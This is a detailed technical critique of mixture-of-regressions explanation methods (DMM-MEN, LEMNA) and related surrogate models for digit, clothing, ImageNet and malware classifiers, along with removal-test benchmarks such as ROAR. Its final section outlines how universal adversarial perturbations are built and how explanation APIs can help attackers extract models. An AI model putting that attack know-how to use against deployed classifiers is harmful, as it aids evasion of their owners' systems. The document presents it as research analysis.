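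The usual remedy is to penalise large coefficients. The lasso adds a penalty $\lambda_1\sum_l|\beta_l|$, which drives many coefficients to zero, while ridge regression adds $\lambda_2\sum_l\beta_l^2$, which shrinks them all. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value and their coefficients need to add up to 2. The lasso penalty is the same for the pairs (2, 0) and (1, 1), so the lasso may keep one pixel and drop the other. The ridge penalty is $4\lambda_2$ for the first pair and $2\lambda_2$ for the second, which favours an even split. However, ridge regression leaves small coefficients on pixels that don't matter. An elastic net adds both penalties, so correlated pixels tend to enter the model together and the coefficients of useless pixels fall towards zero. A heat map built from the result is more likely to show a whole stroke than scattered dots.

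In a Bayesian model, a penalty takes the form of a prior. The elastic-net prior for one component's coefficients is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma_j^2}\sum_l\big(\lambda_1|\beta_{jl}| + \lambda_2\beta_{jl}^2\big)\Big).$$

A single pair $(\lambda_1, \lambda_2)$ would impose the same balance on every component. DMM-MEN instead has $K$ pairs, and the prior for $\boldsymbol{\beta}_j$ is a mixture, $\sum_k w_k f_k(\boldsymbol{\beta}_j)$, where $f_k$ is the elastic-net prior with the $k$-th pair. A second hidden indicator, $c_j$, records which pair component $j$ uses. The component behaves like ridge regression if that pair has $\lambda_1$ near zero, and like the lasso if $\lambda_2$ is near zero. A group of images whose scores depend on a few isolated pixels can therefore have a sparse component, while another group's component has broad, smooth patches.

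Drawing samples directly from this prior is difficult, so Guo and colleagues add a latent variable $\tau_{jl}$ between 0 and 1 for each coefficient:

$$\beta_{jl} \mid \tau_{jl} \sim N\Big(0,\ \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\lambda_2}(1-\tau_{jl})\Big), \qquad \tau_{jl} \sim \text{Inv-Gamma}_{(0,1)}\Big(\frac12, \frac{a^2}{2}\Big), \qquad a = \frac{\lambda_1}{2\sigma_j\sqrt{\lambda_2}}.$$

With $\tau_{jl} = 0$, the coefficient has the same spread as under ridge regression alone. With $\tau_{jl} = 0.99$, its standard deviation is a tenth as large, which keeps it close to zero. A larger $\lambda_1$ makes values of $\tau_{jl}$ near 1 more likely. Each coefficient has its own $\tau_{jl}$, so a pixel with a strong effect can keep a large coefficient while the coefficients of surrounding pixels shrink.

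Another reviewer objected that the paper gave two inconsistent definitions of the prior. In the published version they agree. Let $a = \lambda_1/(2\sigma_j\sqrt{\lambda_2})$ and $b = |\beta_{jl}|\sqrt{\lambda_2}/\sigma_j$. Integrating $\tau_{jl}$ out of the second form gives a result proportional to $\exp(-(a+b)^2/2)$. Expanding the square gives $b^2/2 = \lambda_2\beta_{jl}^2/2\sigma_j^2$ and $ab = \lambda_1|\beta_{jl}|/2\sigma_j^2$, which are the two penalties in the first form.

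### Sampling and relabelling

DMM-MEN estimates its unknowns with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The program starts from a guess and repeatedly redraws each unknown from its distribution given the current values of the others. One round goes roughly as follows.

1. For each image, compute $\pi_j N(y_i \mid \mathbf{x}_i\boldsymbol{\beta}_j, \sigma_j^2)$ for every component, and draw $z_i$ in proportion to these numbers.
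2. Redraw the stick fractions, and so the weights $\pi_j$, from the sizes of the resulting groups. Redraw $\alpha$ too.
3. For each component, redraw $\boldsymbol{\beta}_j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ using only the images in its group.
4. Redraw the $\tau_{jl}$, the indicators $c_j$ and the penalty pairs.

If an unknown's conditional distribution has a standard form, the program uses Gibbs sampling, which draws a new value directly from that distribution. For the other unknowns, it uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which proposes a new value and accepts it with a probability that depends on how well the value fits.

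The components must be matched across draws before the draws are averaged. Swapping the names of components 1 and 2 leaves the density unchanged, so the names may swap partway through the chain. If the two components have slopes +1 and −1, the average slope of "component 1" could then be near 0, which describes neither component. Guo and colleagues match the components with an existing relabelling algorithm.

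The reviewer who questioned the priors also asked about running time and convergence, and wrote that getting a chain to explore $28\times28$ dimensions well "does not seem trivial at all". The published paper gives running times of 105 minutes for MNIST and 115 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures of the same size. Its main text still has no convergence checks. It also omits the values of $R$, $L$ and $V$, the hyperparameters that govern the penalties, although the same reviewer had pointed out that they were missing. A chain can get stuck in one grouping of the images and still produce a tidy heat map. An analyst can guard against this by running several chains from different starting points and trusting only the pixels that recur, much as with repeated extractions of a decision tree.

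Guo and colleagues concede that the global version doesn't extend to very high-dimensional data such as the full-size photographs in ImageNet. There isn't enough data to estimate all the parameters, and even if there were, estimating them would take a great deal of computation. For ImageNet they fit the mixture only to altered copies of a single photograph.

### From coefficients to a heat map

Each component has one coefficient per pixel, and colouring the pixels with the highest-ranked coefficients produces a heat map. The heat maps that Guo and colleagues display show the top 150 of the 784 pixels. The analyst has to choose the cut-off, because this kind of prior pulls coefficients towards zero without making them exactly zero.

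A coefficient is the change in the logit when a pixel's brightness increases by one unit. If the coefficient is 0.3, turning the pixel from black (0) to white (1) raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.57, but raises a probability of 0.99 only to 0.993. A heat map of the coefficients doesn't show how often each pixel varies.

A class with several components has several heat maps. The researchers' code repository, *Black-box explanation of deep learning models using mixture regression models*, includes a worked example for the trouser class of Fashion-MNIST. The program finds several groups of important pixels, but its fidelity tests use only the component with the most images. If the published tests were run the same way, they provide little evidence about how the classifier handles less common kinds of trousers, where it might well have a weakness. The code also reduces the number of dimensions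 before fitting, a step that the paper's main text mentions only for ImageNet.

### Choosing a component without knowing the output

Suppose the target function is $f(x) = |x|$ and the fitted mixture has two components with slopes +1 and −1, equal weights and $\sigma = 0.5$. At $x = 2$, the target's output is 2. The first component predicts 2 and the second predicts −2, which is eight standard deviations from the output. The density of $y = 2$ under the first component is $e^{32}$ (about 80 trillion) times its density under the second. Anyone who knows the output can therefore pick the right component with near certainty.

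Without the output, there is no basis for choosing between the two lines. Each has weight 1/2 at every $x$, so the mixture's average prediction is 0 everywhere. At $x = 2$, for example, it is $\frac12(2) + \frac12(-2) = 0$. If $x$ is spread evenly between −2 and 2, the root-mean-square error of this prediction is 1.15, compared with 0.58 for always predicting 1 and 0 for picking the better line after seeing the output.

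DMM-MEN lacks a gate, a rule that decides from the input alone which component applies. For $|x|$, the gate would choose slope +1 when $x$ is positive and −1 when it is negative. GLEAMS uses the boundaries of its cells as a gate. In DMM-MEN, the weights $\pi_j$ don't depend on $\mathbf{x}$, so the average prediction is $\mathbf{x}\sum_j\pi_j\boldsymbol{\beta}_j$, which is a single linear model however many components there are. Guo and colleagues justify their choice of model by a known result that mixtures of regressions can approximate any probability density accurately. But a mixture can closely approximate the overall distribution of outputs without predicting the right output for each input.

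The missing gate isn't a serious obstacle to explaining a single image, because the analyst can run the target model on the image and use its output to choose a component. The choice can still be wrong. For example, the components $y = x_1$ and $y = x_2$ both perfectly fit an output of 3 at the input (3, 3), although they imply that different features matter.

Measuring fidelity is a bigger problem. Suppose ten lines are unrelated to the target model, but at some input they happen to predict 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5. If the target's output is between 0 and 10, one of the lines will be within 0.5 of it. A low error after choosing the best component is therefore weak evidence that the component describes the model. In their 2017 preprint, Guo and colleagues report a lower approximation error than LIME's, but they compute it on training samples, so it doesn't show how well the mixture would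 predict the target's output on new inputs.

Someone looking for weaknesses also needs to know which images each component covers. A mixture might show that the scores of some 7s depend on one set of pixels and the scores of others on a different set, without showing how to tell the two groups apart. The analyst can partly fill this gap by looking through the images in each group, and may notice that one group is mostly 7s with a crossbar. That observation would be a hand-written gate, which the analyst would need to test on new images.

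### Fitting each class on its own samples

Guo and colleagues fit a separate mixture for each class, using only samples of that class. The mixture for "7" is therefore fitted only to 7s, and a good classifier scores most of them well above 0.5. On the logit scale, the distance from 0.99 to 0.9999 is about as large as the distance from 0.5 to 0.99. Much of what the mixture has to explain may therefore be why the classifier gives one 7 an extremely high score and another only a very high one. The pixels that account for this difference may not be the ones that separate 7s from other digits.

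A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the target model's logit for "7" is $12x_B + x_C - 6$, where each pixel is 0 (black) or 1 (white). Pixel B is white in every 7 and black in every other digit. Pixel C is white in half of the images of each digit. The target model doesn't use pixel D, which is white in every 7 and in half of the images of other digits. The boundary between 7s and other digits depends only on B, since the logit is 6 or 7 when B is white and −6 or −5 when it is black.

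| Fitted on | Coefficient of B | Coefficient of C | Coefficient of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| All digits, with an intercept | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Only 7s, with an intercept | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only 7s, without an intercept | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The table uses the elastic net only to break ties and ignores its shrinkage. B never varies among 7s, so a model with an intercept attributes nothing to it, and the heat map shows only C. Without an intercept, the pixel weights have to account for the average logit of 6.5. B and D are both white in every 7, so the elastic net splits the weight equally between them, and the heat map highlights a pixel that the target model doesn't use.

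The density Guo and colleagues print has no intercept, which matches the last row, but centring both the pixel values and the logits before fitting would have the same effect as adding one. If the last row applies, the heat maps will tend to resemble the average shape of the class, whether or not the classifier relies on that shape. A heat map that looks like a 7 is therefore poor evidence that the explanation is faithful to the classifier.

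Real pixels are less extreme, so B would be black in a few 7s, and if the classifier's logit falls in those images, the fit can pick this up. The logit also compares "7" with all the other digits together, so where the target model is close to linear between the 7s and their neighbours, a slope estimated among 7s does describe the boundary. Still, the coefficients are hypotheses, like the structure of a surrogate tree, and need to be tested on the target model by changing the highlighted pixels. Guo and colleagues ran tests of this kind on their digit and clothing classifiers. Including other digits in the fit, or 7s with patches blanked out, would address the problem before the testing stage.

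### When one component is not enough

Guo and colleagues assume that one component is enough to describe the target model around any given image. The reviewer who questioned the limit on $J$ thought a single prediction might need many components, in which case reading just one could mislead. The reviewer asked what in the model guarantees that few are needed.

The response, which appears in the published paper, is that the assumption doesn't always hold but can be relaxed. One can assign an image to a "mode" (a group of components that together form one peak of the density) rather than to a single component, and combine the group's coefficients linearly. The reviewer praised the rebuttal but still called the assumption "quite strong".

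In the $|x|$ example, the two components form a single peak only where their predictions are at most $2\sigma = 1$ apart, which is for $x$ between −0.5 and 0.5. At $x = 2$ there are two peaks, so the proposal correctly does not combine the lines. At $x = 0$, combining them with equal weights gives a slope of 0, a fair summary of a point where the function turns. Equal weights also give 0 at $x = 0.4$, where the true slope is +1. Weighting each line by how well it fits the known output raises the estimate to about 0.57. Combining components therefore helps near a bend but makes the slope less accurate in the region around it, and the method needs the output to do better than a fixed average. The paper's main text reports no experiment with combined components.

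### LEMNA

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, used a mixture of regressions to explain individual predictions of two kinds of security classifier. The first kind finds where functions begin in the bytes of a compiled program. It is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step, and they trained one for each of the compiler's four optimisation levels, O0 to O3. The second kind classifies PDF files as malicious or harmless using 135 features.

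To explain one output, LEMNA makes 500 copies of the input with random features blanked out, as LIME does. It then fits six components to the target model's outputs on these copies, using expectation–maximisation (EM) instead of MCMC. EM alternates between assigning copies to components and refitting each component to its copies. This takes about ten seconds. LEMNA then selects the component that best approximates the classifier near the input and ranks its coefficients.

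In place of an elastic net, LEMNA uses a fused lasso, which requires each component's coefficients to satisfy

$$\sum_{l=2}^{p}|\beta_{kl} - \beta_{k(l-1)}| \le S.$$

A small $S$ makes neighbouring features have similar coefficients, which suits program code because one instruction often occupies several adjacent bytes. For the byte sequences, Guo and colleagues set $S$ to 0.0001. If this value is taken literally, a component's largest and smallest coefficients differ by at most 0.0001, so the ranking depends on tiny differences. For the PDF features, they set $S$ to 10,000, which makes the constraint very loose.

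The root-mean-square error of LEMNA's approximation was between 0.010 and 0.020 for the four function-start classifiers, compared with 0.153 to 0.178 for LIME. For the PDF classifier, it was 0.026 for LEMNA and 0.118 for LIME. Guo and colleagues attribute the improvement to the mixture's ability to follow a curved boundary. However, the weights in their formula for the mixture, $y = \sum_k\pi_k(\boldsymbol{\beta}_k\mathbf{x} + \epsilon_k)$, don't depend on $\mathbf{x}$, so its average prediction is a single linear model. EM also uses the target's output $y$ to assign copies to components. The improvement must therefore come from using the output to choose a component, or from other differences between the two fitting procedures. Reducing the number of components from six to four barely changed the error (0.0102 to 0.0105), and the published settings don't include a single component, which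 would have shown how much the mixture contributes.

Tests that alter the input are better evidence, because they don't depend on the mixture's own predictions. When Guo and colleagues blanked out the five features, out of 200, that LEMNA ranked highest, the function-start classifiers kept their original answer in at most 25% of cases. LEMNA did better than LIME and random selection in every such test, and on PDF files LIME did no better than random selection.

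They also used the explanations to repair the classifiers. One classifier missed the start of a function because of the two bytes `50 fd` shortly before it. These bytes belong to a jump instruction that usually occurs in the middle of functions. To correct such errors, they made a few copies of the misclassified input, replaced the five most misleading features with random values, added the copies to the training data and retrained the classifier.

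| Classifier | Missed cases, before and after | False alarms, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Function starts, O0 | 3 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Function starts, O1 | 48 → 23 | 33 → 29 |
| Function starts, O2 | 107 → 59 | 129 → 62 |
| Function starts, O3 | 83 → 15 | 41 → 39 |
| Malicious PDF files | 28 → 10 | 13 → 5 |

Total errors fell from 486 to 242. However, according to the code repository, the procedure patches the classifier's testing errors, and the counts in the table also come from the test data. The retrained classifiers were therefore trained on near-copies of the inputs they were then tested on, so the table doesn't show whether the repairs would help on new programs or files. Guo and colleagues also don't report a comparison in which they randomised five features chosen without LEMNA. Much of the improvement might come from extra training on near-copies of difficult inputs, whichever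 features were changed.

Adding more copies for the false alarms reduced false alarms but could increase missed cases, and adding more for the missed cases had the opposite effect. Guo and colleagues chose settings that balanced the two. The repaired O1 classifier in the repository has 24 missed cases and 17 false alarms, compared with 23 and 29 in the paper, so the size of the improvement varies between runs.

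### Local models with a gate and a guarantee

Diaby, Duchesne and Marchand (2026), in *Mixtures of Transparent Local Models*, include the missing gate in their model. The mixture consists of $n$ local linear models, each of which applies to inputs within a radius $r_i$ of a centre $\mathbf{c}_i$, and one external linear model, which applies to all other inputs. The user can supply the centres, such as an insurance company's typical clients, or let the algorithm find them.

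Two balls of radius 1, centred on −1 and +1, are enough to fit $|x|$ for $x$ between −2 and 2. The linear model has slope −1 in the first ball and +1 in the second. At $x = 2$ the mixture predicts 2 without using the output. Balls may overlap, and during training an input in several balls incurs the loss of every model that covers it, so its total loss is zero only if all of those models are right. If overlapping models disagree about a new input, Diaby and colleagues leave the decision to the user.

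They train these models on true labels as an alternative to an opaque classifier, partly because research shows that people can manipulate explanations of such classifiers. But their guarantee holds for any distribution of inputs and labels, so one could replace the labels with a target model's outputs. The mixture would then be a surrogate for the target model, and the guarantee would cover its fidelity on new inputs from the same population.

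The guarantee is a PAC-Bayes bound. It applies to a probability distribution $Q$ over possible models, which the algorithm learns from $m$ training examples, and compares $Q$ with a distribution $P$ fixed beforehand. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|L_D(Q) - L_S(Q)| \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[KL(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\Big] + \frac{\lambda s^2}{2m}.$$

$L_S(Q)$ is the average loss on the training sample and $L_D(Q)$ is the expected loss on new data. $KL(Q\|P)$ measures how far training moved $Q$ from $P$. $\lambda$ is a setting of the algorithm, and $s$ reflects how widely the loss can vary.

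On one synthetic dataset with two known centres, $L_S(Q)$ was 0.292, and adding $KL(Q\|P)/\lambda$ raised it to 0.324. Diaby and colleagues call this "core component" of the bound tight, but the remaining terms are large. With two balls that may overlap, the loss runs from 0 to 2, so the standard value of $s$ is 1. Diaby and colleagues set $\lambda$ to between 1 and 5 times $m$, which makes the last term at least 0.5. The full bound is therefore at least about 0.83, while random guessing in balls that don't overlap has an expected loss of 0.5. The bound is too loose to show that the algorithm works well on this dataset, but its accuracy of 78% on held-out data, compared with 54% for a single linear classifier, suggests that it does.

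On eight real classification datasets, Diaby and colleagues compared their method with the League of Experts, which also combines linear models but gives each a separate region. Their mixtures were clearly more accurate on two datasets (87% against 77%, and 95% against 79%) and differed by less than three percentage points on the rest. On regression tasks, an opaque method was often better than the mixtures, with an $R^2$ of 0.91 against 0.77 in the worst case.

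None of these datasets has more than 45 features, and the method would be hard to extend to images. The algorithm can settle on a poor solution, so Diaby and colleagues restart it $10n$ times for $n$ balls at each of 17 values of $\lambda$, which makes 340 runs for two balls. When the algorithm has to find the centres itself, their formulas work only for Euclidean distance. In pixel space, shifting a 7 a few pixels sideways can put it further from the original than a different digit in the same position, so a ball around one 7 may leave out other 7s and include some 1s. A gate for images is likely to work better on features that stay the same when the object moves, and researchers have built gated mixtures over concepts for full-size photographs.

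## What the mixture model showed about digit and clothing classifiers

Guo and colleagues used their mixture of regressions to look for weaknesses in classifiers of MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing. They used the heat maps to guess which images would mislead each classifier, then made such images and tested the classifiers on them. The 2017 preprint relies on hand-made examples, while the 2018 paper has larger, repeated tests.

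### Approximation error

In the preprint, Guo and colleagues first compared the mixture's outputs with those of a deep network trained on MNIST. The table gives the root-mean-square errors of the mixture and LIME for each digit.

| Digit | Mixture | LIME | LIME's error divided by the mixture's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0040 | 0.4284 | 107 |
| 1 | 0.0264 | 0.3151 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.0017 | 0.2170 | 128 |
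| 3 | 0.0033 | 0.2270 | 69 |
| 4 | 0.0048 | 0.2877 | 60 |
| 5 | 0.0022 | 0.1530 | 70 |
| 6 | 0.0053 | 0.3827 | 72 |
| 7 | 0.0118 | 0.1969 | 17 |
| 8 | 0.0046 | 0.2705 | 59 |
| 9 | 0.0045 | 0.2324 | 52 |

The mixture's error is 12 to 128 times smaller than LIME's. Guo and colleagues attribute this to LIME's random alterations, but the comparison also favours the mixture, because it is scored on training images and its component can be chosen after the output is known. LIME isn't designed to fit a whole class, and its linear model doesn't have to match the network even on the image it explains.

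A surrogate can also easily achieve a small error on images that the network classifies confidently. Suppose the network gives 99% of the training 7s a probability of 1 and the other 1% a probability of 0.9. A surrogate that always outputs 1 then has an error of 0.01, which is lower than the mixture's error for 1s or 7s. This assumes that the errors are differences in probability, which the preprint doesn't specify. An error of 0.004 is therefore weak evidence that the mixture describes how the network works.

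The preprint's evidence from text is better, because it comes from models whose important words can be read directly from the model. These were a random forest and a support vector machine (SVM), both trained to distinguish posts about PC hardware from those about Mac hardware. For each model, the mixture's top four words matched the model's own.

Guo and colleagues then replaced the word "dos" in one PC post with words typical of Mac posts. The forest's confidence in "PC" fell from 94% to between 11% and 20% for the four words on its own list, but only to 58% for "Macintosh", which was on the SVM's list alone. The SVM's confidence fell from 93% to below 2% for the four words on its own list, but only to 60% for "edu", which was on the forest's list alone. The lists therefore predicted how the two models would differ, though only on a single post. They also revealed a likely shortcut in the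 forest, since "edu" probably comes from email addresses.

### Off-centre digits and unreadable patterns

Guo and colleagues made three guesses from the digit heat maps. All the highlighted pixels were near the centre of the image, so the network might recognise only centred digits. The map for 1 suggested that the network would tolerate some rotation. The maps for 4 and 9 looked similar, so the network might confuse them.

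To test the first two guesses, they made off-centre and rotated digits. The network mislabelled every one they show, with close to 99% confidence. They don't report testing the third guess, which anyone could check without an explanation by counting how many 4s in the test set the network labels as 9s.

People can easily read an off-centre digit, so this is a real weakness. But a few hand-made examples don't give an error rate. Shifting all 10,000 test digits by one pixel, then two, and so on would show how far a digit has to move before accuracy drops, and which digits it drops most for.

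The heat maps are poor evidence for the weakness. MNIST's creators scaled every digit to fit a 20-by-20 box and centred it, so the outer pixels are black in nearly every image. The mixture model assigns a near-zero coefficient to any pixel that hardly varies, however the network uses that pixel. The maps would therefore look centred even for a classifier that recognised digits anywhere in the image. They also can't show whether a white dot near the edge would change the network's answer.

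Guo and colleagues also made images by giving random values to the pixels most important for each digit. Many of these images looked nothing like digits, but the network assigned them to the corresponding classes with close to 100% confidence. The preprint doesn't include a control, such as images with random values in other pixels.

### Blanking, filling and building images

The 2018 paper adds controls. It examined a multilayer perceptron, which has separate weights for every pixel, for MNIST and convolutional networks for Fashion-MNIST. Guo and colleagues tested the top 50, 75, 100, 125 and 150 pixels for each class in three ways.

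1. They blanked these pixels in images of the class, and measured how often the classifier still chose the class.
2. In images of other classes, they set the same pixels to their average values in the class, and measured how often the classifier now chose it.
3. They built new images with values typical of the class in the top pixels, and measured how often the classifier accepted them as members of the class.

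For the first two tests, the researchers drew a random 30% of the training images and altered the top pixels in them, repeating this 50 times. As a control, they altered the same number of randomly chosen pixels. Altering the top 50 or 75 pixels changed the classification rates greatly, while the control had no significant effect. The 95% confidence intervals for the two didn't overlap.

In the third test, the classifiers accepted about half of the images built from 50 top pixels, and a considerably larger share for some classes. They accepted very few of the control images, even when 150 random pixels were filled. The paper describes 50 pixels as 9% of the image, but 50 out of 784 is 6.4%.

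The confidence intervals show that the result doesn't depend on which training images were sampled, but a second run of the MCMC sampler might still select different pixels. If the tests used only the largest component, as in the researchers' code, the results also may not apply to unusual members of a class.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the classifiers are vulnerable. A classifier may reject an image that still looks like a 7 if the important pixels are dark, and may accept a noisy image as a 7 if those pixels are bright. The results do show that the top pixels matter more than random ones, but this is an easy test to pass.

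### Why random pixels are a weak control

Most of a digit image is already black, so blanking a random pixel usually changes nothing. Suppose a digit has ink on 150 of its 784 pixels. Blanking 50 random pixels removes about 10 inked pixels on average, and blanking 150 removes about 29. If 40 of the top 50 pixels have ink, blanking those 50 removes more inked pixels than the largest random control. The problem is smaller for clothing, which fills more of the frame.

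Random pixels are also scattered, while the elastic net tends to select whole strokes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, measured how much this can matter for photographs of birds. They removed half of each photograph, chosen without any information about a classifier, and trained new networks on the rest. Accuracy was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 28% when they formed a single rectangle in a random position.

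A stronger control would use only the labelled images, ranking pixels by how much brighter they are in the class than in other classes. If those pixels did as well in all three tests as the pixels chosen by the mixture, the mixture would have added nothing to what the training data already show. This could well happen, because fitting the mixture without an intercept tends to reproduce the average shape of the class. Guo and colleagues don't report such a control.

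Another problem with the second and third tests is that the altered images may really contain the class. Setting 150 pixels of a 3 to their average values in 7s draws a blurred 7 on top of it, and a classifier that answers "7" isn't clearly wrong. Showing that a classifier is vulnerable requires images that people would label differently than it does. Guo and colleagues judge many of their images unrecognisable, but their main text doesn't report asking anyone to label them.

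The control for the third test is also unclear. The paper first describes it as images with random values in every pixel, and later as images with 50 to 150 random pixels filled. If a classifier gives each image exactly one of ten labels, its acceptance rates for the ten classes on the same noise images must average 10%. The rates can all be extremely low only if acceptance required more than being the top label, or if the noise differed between classes.

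### Images unlike the training data

Blanking and filling pixels produces images unlike those the classifier was trained on. It may fail on such images because they are unfamiliar, even if it doesn't normally use the altered pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a network trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there and most of the original fall came from unfamiliarity.

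Their benchmark, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), takes this effect into account.

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method under test.
2. Replace a fixed fraction of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the ranking.

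They checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. When they removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones, accuracy fell quickly in an ordinary removal test, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they began removing the informative features. On photographs, three common explanation methods (gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) appeared to work without retraining but did no better than random rankings under ROAR.

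ROAR wouldn't be a good replacement for Guo and colleagues' tests, because it evaluates a retrained network instead of the original. If either of two strokes is enough to identify a 7, the original classifier may rely on one of them, and a retrained classifier can learn to use the other. An attacker has to fool the original, and the attack still works if the classifier fails only because an image is unfamiliar. But a failure caused by unfamiliarity would undermine the claim that the classifier relies on the same few pixels when it classifies ordinary digits.

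Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, show that one of these two claims can be true while the other is false. They used optimisation to find the order in which to reveal a photograph's pixels so as to restore a network's original prediction most quickly. To find the internal channels that supported this prediction on the intact photograph, they switched off channels until its probability had halved. With those channels off, the optimised pixel orders kept about 80% of their score. The revealed pixels therefore restored the prediction largely through parts of the network that mattered little for the intact photograph.

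The classifier might accept images built from the mixture's top pixels for a similar reason. The risk is probably smaller, because Guo and colleagues fitted the mixture to real digits and didn't optimise the pixels to produce a label. But their tests measure only the classifier's output, so they can't rule it out.

### The choice of fill and the shape of the mask

The results of a removal test also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 explanation methods by removing the most important pixels first, and the ranking of the methods changed considerably with the replacement used. They proved that this happens even for a linear model. When black replaces the removed pixels, the best way to rank pixels is by coefficient times brightness. When random noise is added to the pixels instead, it is best to rank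 them by coefficient alone.

This affects the mixture because Guo and colleagues rank pixels by coefficient. Suppose pixel A has a coefficient of 3 and a brightness of 0.1, and pixel B has a coefficient of 1 and a brightness of 0.9.

| Change | Effect of A on the logit | Effect of B on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the pixel black | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Turn the pixel white | +2.7 | +0.1 |

The heat map ranks A above B, which is the correct order for adding the class to an image but not for erasing it. A developer would therefore need two maps to describe both weaknesses, even if the mixture copied the classifier perfectly.

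The shape of the removed area also affects the score in a removal test. Song and colleagues blurred the heat maps from several explanation methods before running ROAR. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the classifier, but it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 under ROAD, a variant of ROAR meant to reduce bias. The elastic net produces smooth maps by design, so the mixture could do well in a removal test partly because its maps are smooth.

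Despite these problems, removal tests are still a standard way to score explanations. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a network to produce heat maps that score as well as possible on these tests. They report that the maps also do well on other measures, including a check that an explanation changes when the target model's weights are randomised. Zhang and McMillan's result suggests that anyone who optimises for removal tests should also check what happens inside the network.

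*Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-colour and blurred fills, so the result depends less on one arbitrary choice. The test in *F-Fidelity* (2024) has stronger support, because its designers checked it on explanations they had degraded by known amounts and so knew the correct ranking in advance. Guo and colleagues could have checked their tests similarly, by replacing a growing share of the top pixels with random ones and seeing whether the effect shrank steadily.

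### Single images compared with LIME and SHAP

Guo and colleagues also used the mixture to explain individual predictions. For 10,000 images, they kept the 20 segments that each method ranked highest (10 for ImageNet), blanked the rest and ran the classifier on the result. The table shows how often the classifier gave the true label, with the average probability of that label in brackets.

| Dataset | DMM-MEN | LIME | SHAP |
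|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% (99.89%) | 99.95% (99.84%) | 94.10% (94.01%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% (97.59%) | 98.32% (93.49%) | 90.10% (86.03%) |
| ImageNet | 85.6% (69.36%) | 66.05% (47.46%) | 14.20% (7.85%) |

On MNIST, the difference between DMM-MEN and LIME is at most five images in 10,000. The images have black backgrounds, so keeping all the digit's pixels and blanking everything else leaves the image unchanged. A method that finds those pixels will score close to 100%, whichever parts of the digit the classifier uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists keeping the top features and removing them as separate measures of faithfulness. When Hooker and colleagues tried both with retraining, keeping the top pixels distinguished good methods from bad ones much less clearly than removing them did.

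The ImageNet gap is larger and harder to dismiss, although a method that finds the main object would again do well. The 95% confidence intervals for the average probability are 48% to 90% for DMM-MEN and 31% to 69% for LIME. An ordinary interval for an average over 10,000 probabilities would extend at most about one percentage point either way, so these must describe something else or come from far fewer images.

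One ImageNet example points to a possible fault. In a picture of a lion and a tiger cat, DMM-MEN's explanation for "lion" included the cat's whiskers. Removing them from the ten highlighted segments lowered the probability of "lion" from 78.51% to 20.31%. Guo and colleagues regard this as a mistake by VGG16, the network they were explaining. They would have to add cat whiskers to other pictures of lions to find out whether this is a regular weakness.

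Explaining one image took 37.5 seconds for MNIST, 44 for Fashion-MNIST and 139.2 for ImageNet. The global fit for MNIST took about as long as explaining 168 digits one at a time.

There was no global fit for ImageNet. Guo and colleagues write that even the best dimension-reduction methods, including LIME's, couldn't preserve the distribution of the photographs well enough. LIME's patches also don't correspond from one photograph to the next, so a shared coefficient for a patch would be meaningless. The evidence that the mixture can reveal model-wide weaknesses in image classifiers therefore comes entirely from 28-by-28-pixel pictures.

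### Attacks that need no readable summary

Another way to find a weakness that affects a whole model is to search for a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern $\mathbf{v}$ that changes the classifier's label when added to almost any image. The attacker limits the pattern's size, for instance to a brightness change of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel, and looks for one that works on as many images as possible. A typical algorithm goes through a set of images repeatedly. For each image whose label $\mathbf{v}$ doesn't yet change, it adjusts $\mathbf{v}$ to push that image towards a wrong label, then trims $\mathbf{v}$ back to the size limit. The share of new images whose label $\mathbf{v}$ changes is a direct measure of the weakness.

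Guo and colleagues' second test is similar, since it writes the same values into the same pixels of every image from other classes. An optimised perturbation would therefore be a natural comparison, and it might reveal a weakness that the heat map misses. For example, if a classifier's logit is linear with 784 coefficients of size 0.1, turning 50 well-chosen pixels from black to white raises the logit by $50 \times 0.1 = 5$. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises the logit increases it by $784 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 7.84$, provided that every pixel has room to change by that much. A map of the top 50 or 150 pixels wouldn't show a weakness spread across so many pixels.

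An attacker who can't see inside the classifier can train a surrogate for it. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) describes the first stage, model extraction, in which the attacker sends inputs to the target model and trains the surrogate on its outputs. The attacker can then use the surrogate's known weights to design misleading images and try them on the target. Such images often fool both models. The surrogate doesn't have to be readable, so it can be a large neural network, and the method isn't limited to small images.

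Explanations can make a model easier to extract, so a company that publishes them to help auditors may also help attackers. Oksuz and colleagues attacked simple models, such as decision trees and logistic regression, through services that return a LIME or SHAP explanation with each prediction. An attacker can use LIME's explanations to estimate where the model's answer would change, then choose informative inputs near those points. The researchers report needing far fewer queries than earlier attacks to build surrogates of comparable accuracy.

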